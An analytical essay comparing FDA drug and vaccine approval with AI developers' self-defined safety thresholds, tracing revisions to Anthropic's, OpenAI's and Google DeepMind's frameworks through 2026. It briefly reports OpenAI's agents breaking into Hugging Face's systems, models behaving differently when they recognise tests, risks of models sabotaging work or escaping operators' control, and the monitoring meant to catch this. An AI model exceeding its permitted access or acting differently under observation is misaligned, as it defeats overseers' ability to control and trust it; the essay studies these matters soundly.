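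The opposite complaint is that regulators take too long. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) compares two well-known cases. A disputed FDA memo suggested that Vioxx, a painkiller the agency had approved, caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. A critic of the agency estimated that the late arrival of a single heart drug, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Neither number is solid, and the paper notes that nobody had rigorously checked the second. But the comparison shows why a regulator might lean toward caution. Investigators can look for patients harmed by an approved drug, but it is very hard to identify those who died waiting for one.

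The same difficulty limits research on regulators. Carpenter and Ting did not try to count wrong refusals, because most drugs approved elsewhere eventually reach the US, so the usual mistake is delay. For wrong approvals, they had to rely on indirect signs. Of 196 drugs the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, half later needed serious changes to their labels. Of 1,071 drugs from later years, 6.1% came off the market in at least one other highly developed country. These figures don't give the FDA's true error rate, because a label change can mean that doctors learned something no trial could have revealed.

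Carpenter and Ting studied which companies benefit from a regulator's errors. In their model, a quick application from a small company looks suspicious, because the company may have skipped tests it could not afford. The regulator trusts a quick application from a large company more, and so approves more of its bad drugs. After long testing, the pattern reverses. The data on label changes fit the model only loosely. For quick applications from large companies, the effect was clear in a group of just 18 drugs.

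An outside judge can therefore be slow, too close to a company, or wrong. Letting companies judge themselves would remove the delay, but not the other two problems. Biogen wanted to sell aducanumab, and the objections came from the FDA's statisticians, its advisers and later Congress. If Biogen alone had made the decision, no advisory committee would have voted against the drug, and Congress would have had no public official to question.

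## How do AI developers define their thresholds and decide what evidence is enough?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would become "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. The companies would define these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors," including their home governments as appropriate. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

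Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before they signed, Google only four days before the summit. Other developers published theirs later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers. All 12 explain how the company can update the policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Seven cover elicitation, testers' efforts to draw out the most a model can do.

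### The frameworks in force

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on December 2, 2026. The newest version that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, lists is 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further, but its *Safety* page shows no replacement among posts from early October to November 9. OpenAI has a separate document for complying with laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

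The table compares the three, using Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) for the last column.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological or chemical threshold | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
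| Who tests | Company staff, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Company staff, with outsiders in some cases | Company staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can change the text | The board, on a proposal from the same two executives | Company leadership, advised by the same group | Google |
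| What outsiders see | Redacted risk reports every three to six months, and reports on new models | Summaries of results for major releases | Summaries of results for major models |

OpenAI has two threshold levels. "High," the one in the table, requires safeguards before release. "Critical" also requires them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, all without a person guiding each step.

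Each of the biological thresholds contains a word that needs interpretation, such as "significantly," "meaningful" or "severe," and at all three companies the developer's own employees interpret it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, is positive about the new version overall but calls its governance section thin and finds that it still relies on internal judgment.

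Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who does the testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Anthropic gives employees a role in checking its executives. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk report, and Anthropic promises that staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and without retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These employees may know more than any outsider, but they can't overrule the chief executive, and many presumably own shares in the company.

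### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic's most precise threshold is the one for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" what the policy calls "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities.

The doubled rate has to exceed both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

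Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, growth is 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at double the rate. An 18-fold gain would be twice the usual multiple but only about 1.3 times the usual pace (ln 18 ÷ ln 9). If computing power still grew threefold, as in the example, algorithms would have to become 27 times more efficient to reach 81-fold growth, instead of the usual 3 times, which amounts to three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic itself warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

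The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic would not count the second test as met if AI tools were doing much of the research but overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without those tools. This exclusion makes sense because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it means a company could depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without crossing this threshold, as long as those systems could not yet replace the whole human staff.

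The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. As Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. A vaccine sponsor could never have met the FDA's bar by expecting 50% efficacy, though that forecast would have helped the sponsor sell its product, whereas an early forecast by Anthropic brings more precautions. But the word also lets a company decide that it does not expect a doubling, and outsiders can seldom check. According to Zinner, METR listed Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of redactions.

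Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including those from insiders and the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of how its models behave. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, but it does not promise to follow them alone. It recommends that a developer be able to argue that even a hostile government could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive could not get around the internal controls.

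### A strong argument or two numbers

For weapons that do not require new science, Anthropic recommends "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm." The developer has to consider people who use its products and people who steal its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It will probably need safeguards that resist jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving help its developer has tried to block.

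In the summer of 2020, a vaccine researcher could use the FDA's 50% and 30% figures to calculate how many cases and volunteers a trial needed. Once the cases had been counted, there was little left to argue about unless the result was very close.

A safety researcher who wants to build a strong argument knows which attackers to consider, how they might get at the model and roughly which safeguards will help, but not how much evidence is enough. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to jailbreak a model and fail every time. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true jailbreak rate of 0.3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 100,000 attempts by real attackers would produce about 300 successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so the true risk could be higher than this calculation suggests. Anthropic's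 policy doesn't specify an acceptable success rate, a number of test attempts or a level of confidence.

"Significantly more likely" is just as open to interpretation. If a model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, the change could accurately be called a 50% increase or an extra 1 in 20,000. Researchers can't measure such chances directly, because they can't run a trial and count the attacks. Anthropic admits that its approach "creates a challenge," because developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

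The comparison point serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For weapons based on new science, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents a developer from making a dangerous model look harmless by comparing it with a dangerous model from the year before.

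OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no number for "sufficiently." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, argues that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure the company has to be, "so the PF isn’t much of a commitment." Similarly, Google DeepMind (2025) describes its process as ending in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability," which Google itself makes.

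The vaguer criterion has some merit, because a developer with a single number to hit may work on the number and neglect the danger. The 50% vaccine rule had this weakness, since a company could meet it by preventing mild illness. A developer who has to make a strong argument can use any relevant evidence, including test results, attackers' behavior and the company's computer security. But somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong. Congress's "may be effective" test for emergency drugs is at least as vague, and the FDA could still use it to turn down an applicant. At an AI company, the people who judge the argument also run the business that wants to release the model.

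Developers can write precise rules, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows. If the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule sets a time limit and treats doubt as a reason to stop, whereas OpenAI's criterion for releasing a model does neither.

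### What if a competitor is less careful?

Anthropic and OpenAI both tie some of their promises to what other companies do. Anthropic says it does this because the total risk depends on what every company does. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

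Its policy therefore makes promises for three situations:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All close competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will at least match their safety and delay until it can.
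- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

The list omits the most likely situation, a close race with one careless competitor, in which Anthropic has not promised to delay. Nor has it promised to delay if one competitor is secretive, because the second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so. So uncertainty tends to release Anthropic from its promises, whereas a vaccine sponsor with uncertain evidence could not sell its vaccine.

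OpenAI's safeguard requirements, by contrast, normally apply whatever other developers do, but OpenAI may relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The framework's rationale is that a competitor's release could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards can do.

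That reasoning is fairly convincing for misuse. If another company's model gives equally good help with a weapon and has few safeguards, an attacker will use that model, and OpenAI's safeguards will prevent little. The reasoning is much less convincing when the danger comes from the AI system itself. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, because one company's carelessness doesn't reduce the risk from the other's model.

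Comparing yourself with competitors can also let standards slip gradually, much as bio-creep can with vaccines. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, eight such steps can more than double the risk (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the competitor guards against this, if OpenAI judges the comparison correctly. Anthropic relies on disclosure and on approval by its board and trust, and it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

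Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy looked firmer because they included a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The newer policy is at least more explicit about this. Vaccine makers did not need a similar exception because the FDA could hold them all to the same standard.

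### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know their own systems best. Their staff can test a model during training and see how it behaves when colleagues use it, months before outsiders get access. This is a good reason for developers to do much of the testing, but a weaker reason for them to judge the results. A drug company also knows its product better than the FDA does, and it still has to submit its data for the agency to review.

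AI developers can also act faster than a government. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August 18, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, required stronger isolation for risky work and extended its monitoring. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Few regulators could have written such rules in that time, or known which systems to apply them to. But OpenAI's own framework, then 16 months old, had not kept up either, and the company said it needed a broader approach.

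The third reason is that detailed tests go out of date. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set figures such as 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. The company dropped both in 2024, explaining that new research can make specific methods obsolete and that nobody knew enough to say how large the buffer should be. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because such tests might miss new dangers or be too strict. Its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

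Anthropic was probably right about the tests. A test that is too hard for one generation of models can be trivial for the next, and a developer that kept using it would learn nothing. This is a reason to let someone revise the bar quickly, but that need not be the developer. The FDA changed its vaccine guidance when circumstances changed, and sponsors had no vote in the decision. Anthropic's change also removed a check, because the board previously had to agree to the tests before anyone saw the results.

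In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues instead that a company can raise standards by going first, which he calls a "Race to the Top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. This seems plausible for practices a recruit can see, such as publishing risk reports. It will do less for decisions made in private, such as how strictly two executives apply the words "strong argument." Amodei doesn't think example is enough either, and the same essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits.

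## What happened when AI models came close to self-set thresholds?

Anthropic has published the fullest record of such private decisions. It has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, logs each change, and has often explained its judgments about particular models. Outsiders can therefore compare what the policy required with what the company decided, and see whether it changed the policy afterward.

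### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
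- Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to show that models were below the threshold by the required sixfold margin.

The missing techniques matter most because a single try can make a model look much less capable than it would be for an attacker who tries repeatedly. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

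The three-day delay did no obvious harm, and Anthropic said the extra time had improved the tests. But it responded by doubling the interval to six months. It also cleared up the ambiguity and dropped the safety margin, so it dealt with three of the four shortfalls by changing the rule. It promised to change how it tested only for the fourth, the elicitation gaps.

The same revision downgraded a threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the levels of this ability it first had in mind did not call for the stronger safeguards. The revision also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and that threshold later caused the most trouble.

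### Stronger safeguards, fewer insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Doubt about a model therefore led to more safeguards, much as doubt about a vaccine leads the FDA to withhold permission.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. It switched on the stronger safeguards, which it later described as a precautionary decision. These safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection against criminals stealing the model's weights.

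On May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote.

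The company reasoned that the weapons threat depended on many people getting access to an unguarded model. They were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief could give many people access by putting the weights online.

The timing also invites suspicion, since Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before first having to meet it. If Anthropic's security would have failed the old standard, the change let the company release the model on schedule. Otherwise, the change made little practical difference. In both cases, Anthropic alone decided that the change was justified.

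### "More subjective than we would like"

Version 2.2 also had a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company could rule this out with an easier test of whether a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed this test clearly could not replace a researcher, but the test was useful for this purpose only as long as models kept failing it.

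On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than the previous one. METR (2026) reviewed that report and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. The report probably contained much of what an affirmative case would have, so the determination may have had little effect on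 safety that month.

The episode showed how much the burden of proof depends on who applies it. Anthropic's own rule was to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could rule that out. Anthropic was becoming less sure that it could, but it decided that its evidence was still good enough.

An outside reviewer might not have agreed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first full risk report, also from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about model use, but METR thought it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems. By May, Anthropic had already replaced the policy.

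### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on February 24, two weeks after its announcement about Opus 4.6. It explained that fixed capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Models had clearly approached some of the thresholds, but Anthropic often could not tell whether they had crossed them.

The company called this the "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test does not show that a model can help an amateur in a laboratory, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such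 studies ended.

Anthropic's old policy treated an ambiguous model as a dangerous one. The current policy reverses this for the research threshold. It counts the threshold as met "if we determine that" one of two conditions holds, so the threshold has no effect unless Anthropic makes that determination.

For known biological weapons the reversal matters less, because Anthropic promises to keep the safeguards it switched on in 2025 whatever its competitors do.

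### The end of the promise to pause

Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

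Anthropic gave three related reasons for the rewrite:

- Ambiguous evidence made it hard to persuade governments and other companies that the danger was real.
- American politics had turned toward competitiveness and away from regulation.
- Some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

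The company could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Another reason, according to GovAI, is that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold under the old policy could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. The public might then have believed that models were less dangerous than they were.

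Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause, which GovAI says broadened over time. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of its policy on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

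Version 3.0 made other changes that got less attention. It removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic had found so hard to rule out two weeks earlier, along with the duty to write an affirmative case. The remaining research threshold was higher and applied to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Protection against theft by governments became a recommendation to the whole industry. The new version also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which had only been under assessment. GovAI found no explanation in the policy for dropping them.

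In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were at first rather negative about dropping the promise. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract less notice if the company went ahead anyway. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework."

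They became more positive about Anthropic dropping its promise after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but they had always thought that unlikely. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly. They also suggested some easily kept promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level.

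Other critics cared more about trust. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far the company had broken its promises and whether it had benefited from people who acted on them. One critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he denied that the change was a betrayal, arguing that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. Another employee replied that the original plan had depended on governments turning such policies into law. Since that now looked very unlikely, the company was relying on transparency instead.

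Both sides can cite the text. Anthropic stated the commitment in the opening sentence of version 2.2, and GovAI found the escape clause in a footnote.

### Three wordings in 134 days

Anthropic soon changed the new research threshold. On April 2, it clarified that "two years of progress in one" referred to AI capabilities overall. Readers had pointed out that the phrase could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be easier to reach. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive. On July 8, it said that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, however much AI was contributing, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

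On May 26, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now covers models that could replace the experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from a few hundred world-leading specialists. The company said only that the change better matched the threat it was worried about.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
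| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; self-copying no longer triggers safeguards automatically; new threshold for AI research | Mostly lighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Lighter |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; lower research threshold removed; risk reports required | Lighter on safeguards, heavier on disclosure |
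| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling refers to capabilities, not productivity | Lighter than under the other reading |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Heavier |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of weapons rewritten | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count; fewer employees must receive the full risk report; company must disclose redactions | Mixed |

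Anthropic kept judging its new models to be below the research threshold. The April decision on Claude Mythos Preview was close. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests and risks), capabilities were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the bend in the trend. Most of that range is above 2. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold because it attributed the speedup to human research advances, but it held this view with less confidence than ever. It later reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, which it said was not close to replacing its researchers.

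In September, Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, could run influence campaigns. This test concerned a different threshold, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with its second level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models, and because it used simulated people as targets. These objections are sensible, but they were just as true before the test, and a company has less reason to raise them when a model scores low.

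### November 2026

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, but did not say how close to 2 its estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

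The company's position then changed quickly. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its first stock-market filing, on October 26, that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this rough estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how analysts treated the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving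 its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

With a range like that, the burden of proof decides the outcome. The range extends well above 2, so a company could not have ruled out a doubling, but it could not have proved one either.

Readers disagreed about what the estimate meant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

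On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's other risk judgments about the model but rejected this one. Mowshowitz thinks such decisions come down to gathering a lot of data, "and then we vibe," although they usually turn out well.

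The next day, Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy combines two tests. One concerns what a model can do, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The other concerns how fast a series of models is improving, so no single model can pass or fail it.

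Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications," and that more reports would follow. Someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that the threshold had not yet been reached.

Some of the consequences are also unclear. Anthropic's duty to get an outside review depends on whether it has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the research threshold. Its promises to delay if it is well ahead or if all its rivals are careful depend on this too. The November determination did not name a model, so Anthropic could say that it has met the threshold but still has no highly capable model. It has not said so, and the policy leaves the interpretation to Anthropic's staff.

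But soon afterward, on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The policy does not list such a delay among its plans for this threshold. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

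### OpenAI and the "Critical" level

OpenAI had a dispute over its own threshold in February 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" for cyberattacks because it could not rule that level out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company's framework then also required safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or escaping their control, and that OpenAI had not put these in place. OpenAI denied breaking its policy. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it judged this one could not do. OpenAI, like Anthropic, decided what its own unclear rule meant after a model had triggered it.

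By autumn OpenAI had given two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest rating in its framework for cyberattacks, "Critical". At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

That sounds like the pause Anthropic removed from its policy. But OpenAI writes the standard and decides when its safeguards meet it, so a halt can be as short as the company thinks reasonable. Its training pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it presumably judged its safeguards sufficient.

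Outside evidence supported the rating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on December 1 that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was well protected and had no planted weaknesses. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

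The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The result confirmed that OpenAI was right to call the models dangerous, but OpenAI still decided whether to release them.

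### Learning, or moving the bar?

Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions that nobody forced on them. Anthropic switched on safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were needed, disclosed that it had missed a deadline, and declared while listing on the stock market that it had met a threshold for dangerous progress. OpenAI gave its flagship models its worst rating. If the companies had set their own bars only for appearance, they would probably have found reasons to avoid these steps.

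Anthropic mostly kept the promises it could meet at reasonable cost, which is how it described the 2025 safeguards. It dropped the promise to pause and the promise of security against governments before any model had triggered either one. When its models were close to a threshold, its revisions usually made its duties lighter. The revisions that made its duties heavier usually concerned disclosure, oversight or a threshold that its models were still far from reaching.

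Companies learning in good faith could produce much the same pattern. A company finds out that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close enough for the wording to matter, so corrections will cluster around those moments even if nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. Some of Anthropic's corrections were clearly improvements, such as distinguishing researchers' productivity from actual progress. But outsiders can't tell a good correction from a convenient one when the company that benefits from it also approves it.

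The November determination may have depended on the earlier weakening of the policy. Under the old policy, a declaration that AI was dramatically speeding up research would have required, at minimum, security against theft by governments, which Anthropic did not think it could achieve alone. By November 2026, the same declaration led mainly to more monitoring, research and reporting, and Anthropic made it. A company that judges itself may be more candid when the consequences are lighter, so stricter consequences could make its judgments less reliable. The FDA can attach a severe consequence to a failed trial without that problem, because the sponsor does not decide whether the trial failed.

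## Could a bar like the vaccine rule be written for AI?

To set a bar for AI as the FDA did for vaccines, an outside party would need a trial that a model can fail. The closest available is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

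### What is different about AI

A vaccine sponsor has to show a benefit, so a small or careless trial hurts its case. An AI developer usually makes a rule-out argument, a case that its model has not reached a capability threshold. A small or careless test helps that case, just as a small or careless trial helps a drug company that hopes to find no side effects.

Catastrophic attacks are also too rare to count the way Pfizer's trial counted COVID-19 cases, of which it collected 170 in under four months. Even ten years without an attack would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a yearly chance above about 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Testers therefore have to measure a stand-in, such as whether amateurs can carry out a harmless version of the procedure. The vaccine trials also used a stand-in, mostly counting mild illness, but they recorded enough severe cases for the FDA to check that these were also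 less common among vaccinated people.

The pace of new releases is another obstacle. The vaccine Pfizer sold in early 2021 was the one it had tested in 2020, but an AI developer may replace a model before anyone publishes a long study of it. A finding that the old model is dangerously helpful would still be useful, because its stronger successors probably are too, but a reassuring finding can't be relied on once a stronger model comes out.

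Regulators assess updated vaccines by comparing the antibody levels they produce with those from a version that has already been through a large trial. Anthropic used a similar shortcut for Claude Opus 5, arguing that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged very unlikely to act against its developers' intentions. This shortcut works only when the new model is no more capable than the earlier one.

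A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's chief scientist expects this awareness to increase, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

### Writing the rule anyway

Suppose a regulator wanted to copy the FDA's rule as closely as possible. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| | FDA's vaccine rule | A draft rule for an uplift trial |
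|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Confirmed infection or illness | Finishing a harmless version of the dangerous task |
| Control group | Placebo | Internet access without AI tools |
| Best estimate | Efficacy of at least 50% | Success no more than 1.5 times as common with the model |
| Confidence bound | Lower bound above 30% | Upper bound below 2 times |

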